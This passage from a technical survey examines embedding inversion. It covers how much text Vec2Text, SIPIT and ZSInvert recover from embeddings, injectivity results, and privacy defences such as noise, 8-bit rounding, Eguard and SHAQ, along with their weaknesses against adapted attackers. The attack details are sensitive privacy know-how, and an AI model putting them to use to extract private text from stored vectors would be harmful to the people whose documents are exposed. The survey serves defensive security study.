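| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 92.0% | 128 bits | 89 bits | 117 bits |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | 60.9% | 128 bits | none | 77 bits |
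| ada-002, 81 tokens | 8.0% | 324 bits | none | 26 bits |

(The estimates assume that the texts Vec2Text gets wrong are about as predictable as the rest.)

The figure of 26 bits for longer passages is surely too low, because the imagined decoder discards every imperfect reconstruction. Given a faulty reconstruction, a model could encode the original in far fewer bits, since most of the words are already there. Nobody seems to have published that bit count for Vec2Text, although calculating it would take little compute.

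In practice, researchers have to estimate $H(X)$ with a language model that doesn't see the embedding, which amounts to the no-embedding control expressed in bits. Because such a model overstates $H(X)$, the difference between the two scores is an estimate and not a guaranteed minimum. Researchers can also calculate this difference for a single text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can then be negative, which means the model would have done better by ignoring its input.

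### An inverse that nobody can find

High mutual information alone doesn't make a text recoverable. A 256-bit cryptographic hash of each passage is a counterexample. If there are $2^{128}$ plausible passages, the expected number of pairs sharing a hash is less than one, so the hash has about 128 bits of mutual information with the passage, slightly more than the estimate for GTR-base. A table listing every passage next to its hash would invert it exactly, but nobody could build a table with $2^{128}$ rows, and a good hash doesn't indicate which passages to try first.

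An inverse exists for any function that gives different outputs to different inputs, so proving that one exists is a weak result. Badger distinguishes three meanings of "invertible". The strictest requires every possible output to correspond to exactly one input, which is not true of ordinary language models. Another requires only that the model give a different vector to each text in some finite collection, which almost every model does. Badger's own definition requires that someone can find the inverse with reasonable effort, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100 graphics card.

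In practice, Vec2Text can recover short texts from their embeddings. A successful inversion like this is stronger evidence than high mutual information because it shows that a trained network can extract the information.

### Are language models one-to-one?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that certain language models almost never give two texts the same vector. ("Injective" is the mathematical term for a function that never maps two inputs to the same output.) Their theorem concerns the vector $\mathbf{r}$ that a model computes at the last token of a text. After $T$ steps of training, when the model's weights are $\theta_T$,

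$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s;\theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta_T)$$

holds with probability one for all texts $s$ and $s'$ up to the model's maximum length. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with causal attention, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.
- The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
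- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, does not.
- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, on single examples, small batches or all the data.

The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two different texts as a function of the weights. Because this function is analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two texts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision between them. Because there are only finitely many pairs of texts,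 the probability of a collision between any pair is also zero. A training step can't compress a region of weights with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions either.

The theorem doesn't set a minimum distance between vectors, so the vectors of two texts could differ only in the twentieth decimal place and still satisfy it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed collection called The Pile and Python code, and compared about five billion pairs. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In the final layers of four models, the closest pairs were between 0.6 and 9.0 apart. They then took the ten texts whose vectors were closest to others, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion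 pairs per model, again with no collisions.

These tests are easier to pass than the number of pairs suggests. If a model gave every text a random 40-bit label, the chance of any match among five billion pairs would be below 1%. The labels would almost certainly pass the first test, even though 40 bits are far too few to specify a 32-token passage. The measured distances are better evidence than the absence of matches, but they cover only the texts in the sample.

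Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text exactly. It needs the model's weights and one layer's vectors at every position. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials, while testing whole texts could take $10^{90}$. SIPIT uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first.

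On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 texts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. One text in ten consisted of random tokens, so a prior about likely English can't explain the result. But SIPIT had 20 vectors for each text, and each vector had to identify only one token, which takes about 15 bits. An inverter with a single pooled vector has to recover all the tokens at once and can't confirm them one by one. Nikolaou and colleagues say their theorem makes exact recovery from the final vector possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

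The theorem doesn't cover most of the embeddings that inversion researchers have studied. GTR-base, for example, averages the vectors of all its tokens, and its attention runs in both directions. Some newer encoders, such as Qwen3-Embedding, come much closer to the assumptions because they use the last token's vector from a decoder-only model, but they are trained by comparing related texts, while the proof assumes the usual token-prediction loss. The argument may well extend to averages, since an average of analytic functions is analytic, but someone would still have to show that for every pair of texts, some set of weights gives them different averages. Nikolaou and colleagues list vision transformers as an open problem.

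### Unrelated texts with high similarity

A decoder will struggle if very different texts have nearly the same vector, even if no two texts share one exactly. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, tried to construct such texts. Given a target text and the model's weights, their program adjusts a blend of words to raise the model's score for similarity to the target, then searches for real words that keep the score high. It excludes the target's content words and the 500 to 2,000 other words that the model scores as most similar to the target.

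One of their targets was a system that chooses the next line in a conversation. It embeds the conversation and each of 20 possible replies as pooled vectors and picks the reply with the highest score. The constructed texts came first 99.8% of the time, or 86.0% when the program also had to produce natural-looking sentences. In one example, someone says they trained as a vet but didn't like it, and the top reply is a garbled advertisement for a Canadian pharmacy.

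These are not collisions in the theorem's sense. The system scores a reply by taking the dot product of its vector and the conversation's, so a long vector can score highly without pointing in quite the same direction. The constructed texts scored 23.8 on average, compared with 17.1 for the genuine replies, but a higher score doesn't mean that their vectors match. There is also no reason to expect a genuine reply to have the same vector as the conversation it follows. Most of the other systems in the study read both texts together and produce a score without embedding either separately, so their results have little bearing on inversion.

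Strange texts like this also hardly affect mutual information, which weights each text by its probability. A decoder with a good prior would reject the pharmacy advertisement however well its vector fitted. Collisions between ordinary sentences would matter much more, but Morris and colleagues found no sign of them.

Exact collisions occur in image networks. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies that found pictures from different classes with identical representations, and others that traced some shared feature vectors to ReLU. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so any change that affects only negative values disappears. This is consistent with the theorem, which excludes activation functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU.

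### How much comes out of longer texts

Badger measured how much of a text a trained decoder can recover from one vector. He trained several small encoders for different purposes on educational web pages, froze them, and trained a new decoder for each to reproduce the 512-token input from the last token's vector. Some encoders were transformers with vectors of 512 numbers. The others were masked mixers, which replace attention with a simpler way of combining positions, and had vectors of 1,024 numbers.

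| What the encoder was trained to do | Tokens correct, transformer | Tokens correct, masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Predict the next token | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Predict the next token, then retrieve related texts | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Reproduce its input | 33.5% | 77.0% |
| Reproduce its input, tested with its original decoder | 43.3% | 91.8% |

Training for prediction or retrieval made almost no difference to the number of tokens recovered. The 4.7% recovered from each of the two untrained encoders may only reflect a decoder that always guesses the most common token. Encoders with vectors of the same length retained much more information when their training rewarded it, so vector size was not the obstacle.

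The last two rows check the method on encoders trained to reproduce their input. A new decoder trained on the frozen encoder got 10 to 15 percentage points fewer tokens right than the original decoder, so the method misses some of the information known to be there. Badger considers the shortfall minor, but it is much larger than the differences between the first three rows.

An embedding can also retain a fair amount of information when the decoder gets only a small share of tokens right. Training the transformers for next-token prediction reduced the decoder's loss by about 0.6 bits per token compared with random weights. Over 512 tokens, that is more than 300 bits, well above the 128 bits in a whole 32-token passage. Spread across so many tokens, this information might indicate a page's subject and typical vocabulary without determining any particular word.

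Badger's other measure, the entropy ratio, compares the decoder's loss with that of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, so a decoder can raise its score just by learning that "the" is common. The untrained encoders score 0.26 and 0.34, so the retrieval encoders' scores of 0.29 and 0.38 don't mean that their vectors hold 29% and 38% of the input's information.

Larger models gave similar results. A decoder working from BERT large's vectors got 40% of the tokens right for 16-token texts, 12% for 64 tokens and 6% for 512. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the figures were 35%, 11% and 5%. These scores are far below Vec2Text's results with GTR-base, but Badger used a single token's vector from models that weren't built to summarise a text in that vector. His decoder also had only one attempt, without feedback from the encoder. Vec2Text's first decoder got no passage exactly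 right under the same restriction.

The Llama results seem to clash with the theorem because Badger uses "information" in a different sense from Nikolaou and colleagues. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when an inversion of such a model fails, "it is not because the information is missing", while Badger calls the same kind of vector information-poor.

### Present, usable and used

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever has to extract it. They start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of models, for example all linear models or all networks of a certain size. For an embedding $E$ and a text $X$, the uncertainty that remains for this set is the lowest average loss that any of its models can reach:

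$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid E) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[E](X)\big].$$

Usable information is the improvement over the best model in the set that doesn't see the embedding:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid E).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. For a reader with realistic computing power, its usable information is close to zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to neural networks, where a representation can contain a property in such a convoluted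 form that a simple model can't extract it.

Processing can increase usable information, but it can never increase mutual information. Decrypting a message makes more of its information usable, and so does Vec2Text's loop of guessing the text, embedding the guess and correcting it. The target embedding stays the same, but the encoder's feedback lets the decoder extract far more information from it.

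A larger set of models cannot raise either loss in the definition, but it may reduce the difference between them, so each size of decoder needs its own no-embedding control.

Whether a system actually uses the information is a separate matter again, and calls for a different kind of evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The vector depends on the detail | Inputs that differ only in the detail get different vectors |
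| Usable | A stated kind of decoder can recover the detail | The decoder beats its no-embedding control on new inputs |
| Used | The detail affects what a system does with the vector | The system's output changes when someone alters or removes the detail |

Badger found that a decoder did not use information that was present and usable in its input. He trained the decoder to copy a text, giving it ordinary tokens along with vectors from an encoder that had been trained to reproduce its own input. The vectors contained nearly everything the decoder needed, yet at first they didn't help at all. He suspected that predicting the next token from the previous ones was easier, so the decoder never learned to use the vectors. Its copying improved when he first trained it to reproduce the text from the vectors alone and then added the tokens.

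A successful inversion shows that an embedding contains a detail and that the decoder used can recover it. A search engine that compares whole vectors may rank documents in almost the same order with or without that detail. The experiment on protected CLIP vectors came closer to testing whether other systems use such details, because a language model became worse at counting objects and reading text after the researchers altered the vectors.

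### Does abstraction require loss?

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier that can't lose any information until its last step, to test whether classification requires losing it earlier. Many researchers have assumed that classifiers work by gradually discarding whatever doesn't help to name the object, and the blurred reconstructions from higher layers seemed to support this.

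Each block of the network splits its features into two halves, $x_j$ and $\tilde{x}_j$, and computes

$$x_{j+1} = S\,\tilde{x}_j, \qquad \tilde{x}_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde{x}_j).$$

$S$ only rearranges numbers, for instance by turning a square of four neighbouring positions into one position with four times as many channels. $F$ is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs and doesn't need an inverse. To undo the block, a program reverses the rearrangement to get $\tilde{x}_j$, computes $F(\tilde{x}_j)$ again and subtracts it from $\tilde{x}_{j+1}$, which leaves $x_j$. Repeating this from the last block to the first recovers the picture, apart from small rounding errors.

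Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of their network on ImageNet. One adds zeros at the start to widen the features, and the other represents each picture with exactly as many numbers as it has colour values.

| Network | Invertible | Classification error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | No | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, widened | Yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
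| i-RevNet, same size as the picture | Yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The widened invertible network is as accurate as the standard ResNet but has seven times as many parameters. An invertible network with about as many parameters as the ResNet is two percentage points less accurate, though Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning would narrow the gap. Discarding detail may therefore somewhat reduce the number of parameters needed for accurate classification, but it isn't necessary. A network can arrange its features so that a simple final step identifies the category while all the other details remain, so a high classification score is no evidence that an encoder has dropped them.

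Jacobsen and colleagues also found that, in many directions in feature space, a tiny change in the features corresponds to a large change in the picture. Some detail therefore survives only as very small differences between vectors. The exact inverse can recover this detail because it reverses the network's calculations. A decoder trained on examples could easily miss it, so a blurred reconstruction from an ordinary classifier's features doesn't show that the detail is gone.

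i-RevNet has no bearing on whether a small vector can do the same. As *PIE* (2021) points out, it doesn't compress the picture and is invertible only up to the last layer. In the version that matches the picture's size, the features before that layer still contain 150,528 numbers. The network then averages them over 49 positions, which leaves 3,072, and no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the picture.

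## What do noise and quantisation show about where the detail is held?

A little random noise in a text embedding hardly affects search results but ruins Vec2Text's reconstructions. Storing the embedding's numbers less precisely has a similar effect. This suggests that wording depends on small differences between vectors that matter little for search. The geometry suggests that most of the wording probably survives the noise, but in vectors that Vec2Text wasn't trained to decode.

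### How far noise moves a vector

Morris and colleagues tested noise as a defence by replacing each GTR-base embedding $e$ with

$$\tilde{e} = e + \lambda\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ holds 768 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. They ran Vec2Text on the noisy vectors for ten rounds of correction. They also measured search quality on the BEIR collections, using only the first 32 tokens of each text. Their measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a search engine for ranking relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

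GTR-base's vectors have length 1, and the noise has a length of about $\lambda\sqrt{768}$. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+768\lambda^2}}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Length of the noise | Cosine to the original vector | Average nDCG@10 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
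| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, search quality drops by 2%, while BLEU falls to 13% of its original value. On MS MARCO, nDCG@10 drops only from 0.647 to 0.633.

According to the paper's text, search quality holds up at $\lambda = 0.1$ and BLEU drops by 10%, but the paper's table shows search quality near zero at that noise level. The text's description fits the results at $\lambda = 0.001$.

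Search tolerates noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ because it uses only one number per document, the similarity between the document's vector and the question's vector $q$. Noise in the document's vector changes this similarity by $\lambda\, q\cdot\epsilon$, which is typically about $\lambda$ because $q$ also has length 1. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the noise moves the vector by 0.28 but changes the similarity by only about 0.01. At $\lambda = 0.1$, similarities change by about 0.1, and in a collection of a million documents, the noise would raise some irrelevant document's similarity by nearly 0.5.

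Two passages can differ a good deal in wording and still have embeddings with a cosine of 0.96. After Vec2Text's first correction of GTR-base passages, the reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.96 to their targets and a BLEU score of 50.7, but none is exact. Noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore moves a vector about as far as replacing the passage with a half-correct version would. A search engine could treat the passage and the half-correct version almost alike.

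### Is the original still the best match?

Two embeddings can have the same cosine similarity to the original embedding but differ from it in different ways. The embedding of a half-correct text differs in the particular directions that its wrong words affect. Random noise adds only about 0.01 in each of the 768 directions, so the differences between candidate texts may still be clear enough to detect.

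Suppose an attacker has narrowed the choice to two texts, the original with clean embedding $a$ and a wrong one with clean embedding $b$. The noisy vector lies closer to the wrong text only if the noise along the line from $a$ to $b$ exceeds half the distance between them. The probability of this is

$$\Pr\left(z > \frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{2\lambda}\right), \qquad \lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)},$$

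where $z$ is a standard normal random number.

| Cosine between the two texts | Wrong choice at $\lambda = 0.001$ | Wrong choice at $\lambda = 0.01$ | Wrong choice at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | under one in a billion | under one in a billion | 24% |
| 0.999 | under one in a billion | 1.3% | 41% |
| 0.9999 | under one in a billion | 24% | 47% |

The biography of Nabo Gass with the wrong birthday and town had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original. Even allowing for rounding in that figure, adding noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ to the original's embedding would leave it closer to the wrong version than to the original less than one time in a million. Noise at this level would obscure only much finer differences.

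A real attacker has to consider far more than two texts, which gives chance more opportunities to favour a wrong one. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits how many bits the noisy vector can carry in total:

$$\frac{768}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{768\lambda^2}\right).$$

The formula gives an upper limit of about 1,460 bits at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 68 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$. A 32-token passage has an entropy of roughly 128 bits, so its wording fits easily within the limit at the weaker noise level but not at the stronger one. GTR-base surely doesn't arrange its vectors well enough to reach the limit. The stronger noise must destroy some of the wording, but it also destroys search.

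Vec2Text's failure at $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore looks more like brittleness than missing information. Without noise, the corrector revises a guess using the difference between its embedding and the original's, which has a length of about 0.14 when their cosine is 0.99. The noise adds a random vector twice as long, and Morris and colleagues trained the corrector only on clean vectors, so it never learned to ignore noise. Ranking candidates should still work, because the original text would have a cosine of about 0.964 to the noisy target, compared with 0.954 for the wrong guess, so the more likely problem is that the corrector stops proposing the right text.

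Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy vectors might help Vec2Text. Anyone with their five million training pairs could test this by adding noise to the vectors, without querying the encoder again. They also warn that even when the BLEU score is low, an attacker could still infer something coarser, such as the clinical area of a medical note.

### Rounding to eight bits

Quantisation stores each number in a vector with fewer bits, usually to save space. Seputis and colleagues tested it as a defence that doesn't require choosing a noise level. They rounded each number in GTR-base's vectors to one of at most 256 values, then converted them back to the original scale for search and inversion. One version scales the vector so that its largest number becomes 127. The other stretches the range between the smallest and largest numbers over all 256 values. The two versions' BLEU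 scores differ by less than one point, so the table shows only the first.

| Collection | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, 8-bit | BLEU, original | BLEU, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Seputis and colleagues conclude that rounding mostly damages the fine detail that inversion needs. However, the rounded vector still takes up 6,144 bits, 48 times the entropy of a 32-token passage, so it could still hold the text.

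The drop in BLEU is also surprisingly large for such a small change to the vector. A typical number in a GTR-base vector is about 0.036. Even if the largest is 0.2, the rounding errors together have a length of only about 0.013. That is less than half the length of the noise at $\lambda = 0.001$, which lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by only a tenth in the original study, whereas rounding lowered it by two-thirds on ArguAna.

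Vec2Text may be unusually sensitive to rounding, or something else in the experiment may have lowered the scores. Measuring the cosine between the original and rounded vectors would help show which. Seputis and colleagues also cite support for the general finding from Zhuang and colleagues, who used other quantisation methods and found that inversion got worse while search still worked well.

In either case, the result gives little evidence of what an attacker could recover after adapting to the defence. Seputis and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could train an inverter on quantised vectors or try to remove the rounding errors before inversion, but they test neither approach.

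### An inverter that tolerates noise

ZSInvert keeps working at the noise level that defeats Vec2Text, although it recovers less of the text to begin with. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, its developers added noise to the embeddings of 32-token MS MARCO passages and measured token F1:

| Encoder | No noise | Noise at 0.001 | Noise at 0.01 | Noise at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59.5 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 30.3 |
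| GTE | 52.9 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 30.0 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 37.8 |
| GTR | 54.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 32.2 |

At noise levels up to 0.01, the changes are small and go in both directions, so they are probably variation between runs. ZSInvert only ranks texts by their similarity to the target, much as a search engine ranks documents, so noise that leaves search rankings intact should also leave ZSInvert's rankings intact. The attacker can still query the clean encoder, so only the target embedding contains noise.

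These scores show that many of a passage's words survive the noise, but not that its exact wording does. Vec2Text's first guess for GTR-base had a token F1 of 67 on other passages without matching any of them exactly. The scores at 0.1 are even harder to interpret, because ZSInvert's correction model was trained on MS MARCO passages and might get some common words right whatever the vector contained. Running ZSInvert with random target vectors would show how many words it gets right this way.

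Vec2Text also recovers some words from noisy vectors. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* reports Vec2Text's results on ten BEIR collections with noise at 0.01. ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69–0.98 to 0.36–0.44. BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on the same scale, fell below 0.09. Vec2Text thus kept around half of its word overlap but lost nearly all of the phrasing.

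### Training a network to remove the text

Random noise affects all directions alike, whether or not they matter for search. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, tried to remove the text selectively. Their defence, Eguard, passes each embedding through a 24-layer transformer that outputs a new vector of the same size. They trained this network to reduce the information the vector shares with the text while keeping the vector useful for four tasks: judging sentiment, comparing the meaning of two sentences, finding similar questions and summarising. (Their printed formulas would increase the shared information, presumably because of a sign error.)

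The attacker was a GPT-2 decoder like GEIA's. Across four encoders and four datasets, Eguard reduced the attacker's token F1 from 82–99 to 3–6, while scores on the four tasks fell by at most 2.3 points. Two defences based on differential privacy, a formal standard that limits what an output can reveal about its input, protected the text less and lowered task scores more. When T5's vectors were used to find similar questions, the attacker still reached an F1 of 22 to 24, and task accuracy fell from 97% to about 50%.

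Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. A decoder trained on a large set of Eguard's output vectors scored only about 6, and a network trained to turn those vectors back into the original ones helped an attacker recover less than 8% of the tokens. The evidence for Eguard is therefore stronger in one respect than the evidence for noise or rounding, which comes from inverters trained on clean vectors.

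However, a GPT-2 decoder is a weak test of whether the text is gone. A similar decoder scored only 1.0 BLEU on passages that Vec2Text could mostly reproduce exactly. An attacker with a copy of Eguard could also embed guesses, pass them through the same network and compare the results with the target, as Vec2Text does. The F1 of 6 is also suspiciously low. Most English sentences share words such as "the", so a decoder that had learned only which words are common might score higher.

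The summarisation results also make it doubtful that the content is gone. With T5's vectors, the summaries' ROUGE score fell only from 39.6 to 38.3, while the inverter's token F1 on texts from the same dataset fell from 95.2 to 3.6. If the summariser worked from the protected vector alone, that vector still contained enough information for a summary almost as good as before, but the inverter did not recover it.

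Eguard also slows training, with each batch taking 1.6 to 3.4 times as long. When Liu and colleagues used a network trained on one encoder's vectors to protect another's, both the protection and the task scores became noticeably worse.

### Storing questions instead of documents

SHAQ, a 2026 defence described in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, stores embeddings of questions that a document could answer instead of the document's own embedding. A language model writes the questions, and a program sorts them into ten groups by similarity and picks one from each. The database stores the embeddings of these ten questions in random order, mixed with those from other documents. A separate list records which document each question belongs to. When a user's question resembles a stored one, the system returns the corresponding document.

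With SHAQ, search quality stayed close to that of an ordinary database on most of the ten collections. The change in nDCG@10 ranged from a gain of 0.04 on SciFact to a loss of 0.07 on ArguAna. The text Vec2Text recovered from a single stored vector had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.27 with the document, compared with about 0.40 under noise. An attacker who knew how SHAQ worked and combined several stored vectors raised the score from 0.27 to 0.34.

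SHAQ removes the document's own vector from the database, so it provides no evidence about how that vector stores the document's wording. It does show that search can work well without that vector. However, the ten questions stored for each document together contain between 48% and 80% of its tokens, depending on the collection, so an attacker who recovered and grouped them all could learn much of its content. The database also needs ten vectors per document, and its owner has to run a large language model on every document in advance.

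An earlier defence multiplies every vector by a secret number. SHAQ's developers left it out of their tests because they consider it equivalent to no defence. The multiplication doesn't change a vector's direction, which holds all of GTR-base's information about the text, so an attacker can undo it by rescaling each vector to length 1.

### How to treat stored embeddings

Security researchers mostly advise organisations not to rely on embeddings being hard to read. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting them "in the same way as one would protect raw text", possibly by law as well as by technical means. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* advises against storing embeddings of sensitive documents in a database that their owner doesn't fully trust. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 review, lists embedding inversion among the main threats to systems that give retrieved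 documents to a language model. The countermeasures it covers include noise, access controls and homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare vectors without decrypting them. Access controls and encryption are safer than light noise or 8-bit rounding, because they still protect the text if someone builds a better inverter.

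## Do encoders trained without a decoder discard detail?

Some encoders trained without a decoder do discard detail, but not always the detail their designers wanted them to discard. In a test on a simple Pong game, a JEPA called LeWorldModel retained the score but not the ball. Other image encoders retained colours that their training should have taught them to ignore. The published I-JEPA reconstructions come from averaged vectors and one kind of decoder, so they can't show that fine detail is missing from the full grid of patch vectors.

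### From "may" to "does"

Yann LeCun proposed JEPAs in a 2022 position paper. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes the aim as learning representations that are useful for planning and other tasks without anyone specifying in advance what they should contain. Predicting embeddings is supposed to help. A network that predicts the pixels of a hidden piece of lawn has to guess at every blade of grass and will mostly guess wrong. If it predicts an embedding instead, the encoder can remove that error by leaving the blades out.

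*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, the I-JEPA paper, makes this claim in three strengths, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Wording in the I-JEPA paper | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training allows the encoder to drop detail | Details are "potentially eliminated" | A loss function that doesn't reward detail |
| Training tends to make the encoder drop detail | A conjecture that "irrelevant pixel-level details are eliminated" from the prediction targets | Comparisons between encoders trained in different ways |
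| A particular trained encoder has dropped detail | I-JEPA "discards the precise low-level details as well as background information" | Tests of that encoder's vectors |

I-JEPA's loss allows the encoder to drop detail, since no term compares anything with the original pixels. To support its conjecture that the encoder does so, the paper compares two versions of the training. A linear classifier trained on 1% of ImageNet's labels reached 66.9% accuracy when the loss compared embeddings and 40.7% when it compared pixels, even though the pixel version trained for longer. This is good evidence that predicting embeddings makes the category easier to extract. But i-RevNet, the invertible classifier, makes categories easy to extract and still keeps the whole picture, so the comparison provides little evidence about what I-JEPA's embeddings have lost.

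Another result in the I-JEPA paper is evidence against a large loss of spatial detail. A linear model estimated distances in computer-generated scenes equally well from I-JEPA's vectors and from those of a masked autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct pixels (72.4% for both). The masked autoencoder's vectors were better for counting objects, at 90.5% against 86.7%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the I-JEPA results used an average of the patch vectors, while the masked autoencoder results used a separate vector for the whole picture.

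### Colours that training should have removed

A decoder trained after the encoder can test the strongest of the three claims more directly. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built one called RCDM, for representation-conditioned diffusion model. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture $x$ and gives the decoder $g$ both the noisy picture and the clean picture's embedding $\phi(x)$. The decoder learns to estimate the noise by minimising

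$$\lVert g(x+\epsilon,\ \phi(x))-\epsilon\rVert.$$

The encoder stays frozen. Each run starts from different noise and so gives a different picture for the same vector.

Bordes and colleagues applied RCDM to invariance-based encoders, including DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give similar embeddings to altered views of the same picture. The backbone, the main part of the network, produces a vector of 2,048 numbers. During training, a small network called the projector transforms this vector, and the loss applies only to the projector's output. After training, users normally discard the projector and keep the backbone.

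The test altered one photograph in several ways, embedded each version and checked whether the decoded samples changed to match.

| Change to the photograph | Do samples from the backbone's vector follow it? | Do samples from the projector's output follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in or out | Yes | Yes, at least for DINO |
| Removing the colour | Yes | Mostly not |
| Changing the background's colours | Yes | Mostly not |
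| Shifting the picture vertically | No | No |

The decoder's prior could supply plausible colours for any photograph, but it can't easily explain why the samples are grey just when the input is grey. The backbone's vectors must therefore contain information about colour, even though training included random colour changes to teach the encoder to ignore them. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the belief that such vectors are invariant is mistaken. They compared a modest number of pictures by eye, which is enough for a property as obvious as grey versus colour but less so for finer ones.

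The projector's output seems to lose more detail than the backbone's. Its samples vary more in content, and a linear classifier reaches only 61 to 65% accuracy on ImageNet from it, compared with 69 to 75% from the backbone. A simple explanation is that the loss penalises colour information only in the projector's output, so that information can remain in the backbone's. Length may also matter, because DINO's projector reduces the vector to 256 numbers. Barlow Twins' projector outputs 8,192 numbers, and its samples differ little from the backbone's, except that they are less sensitive to colour shifts.

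Bordes and colleagues also found severe loss in an encoder trained with VICReg, another method of this family, using cropping as the only alteration. Samples decoded from a picture of a guitar had the guitar's colours but not its shape. A classifier on top of this encoder reached 95% accuracy on its training pictures and about 20% on new ones. Two crops of a picture usually share their colours, so the encoder could match them by colour and texture alone. An encoder trained without a decoder can thus keep colour and lose shape, or keep both, depending on the alterations used in training.

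I-JEPA has no projector between the encoder and its targets. Its loss compares the predictor's estimates with the target encoder's patch vectors, and the target encoder is the network people use after training. The fact that DINO and SimCLR backbones retain colours therefore doesn't imply that I-JEPA's encoder retains similar detail.

### What varies in I-JEPA's samples

The I-JEPA paper trained RCDM decoders to reconstruct images from the predictor's estimate of a hidden block, the target encoder's vector for a whole picture and, for comparison, a vector from MSN, an invariance-based encoder.

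| Vector | What stays the same between samples | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA's predictor, averaged over a hidden block | The part of the object and its pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car | Fine detail and background |
| I-JEPA's target encoder, averaged over the picture | The objects and their poses | Fine detail and background |
| MSN's encoder | The general content of the picture | Fine detail, pose, size and even the number of objects |

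The constant properties are good evidence of what I-JEPA's vectors contain if they match the original and the decoder couldn't have guessed them. Pose is a reasonable example, since birds face in many directions. I-JEPA also seems to keep more of a picture's layout than MSN does. This fits with I-JEPA predicting depth better than DINO and iBOT, which, like MSN, are invariance-based encoders.

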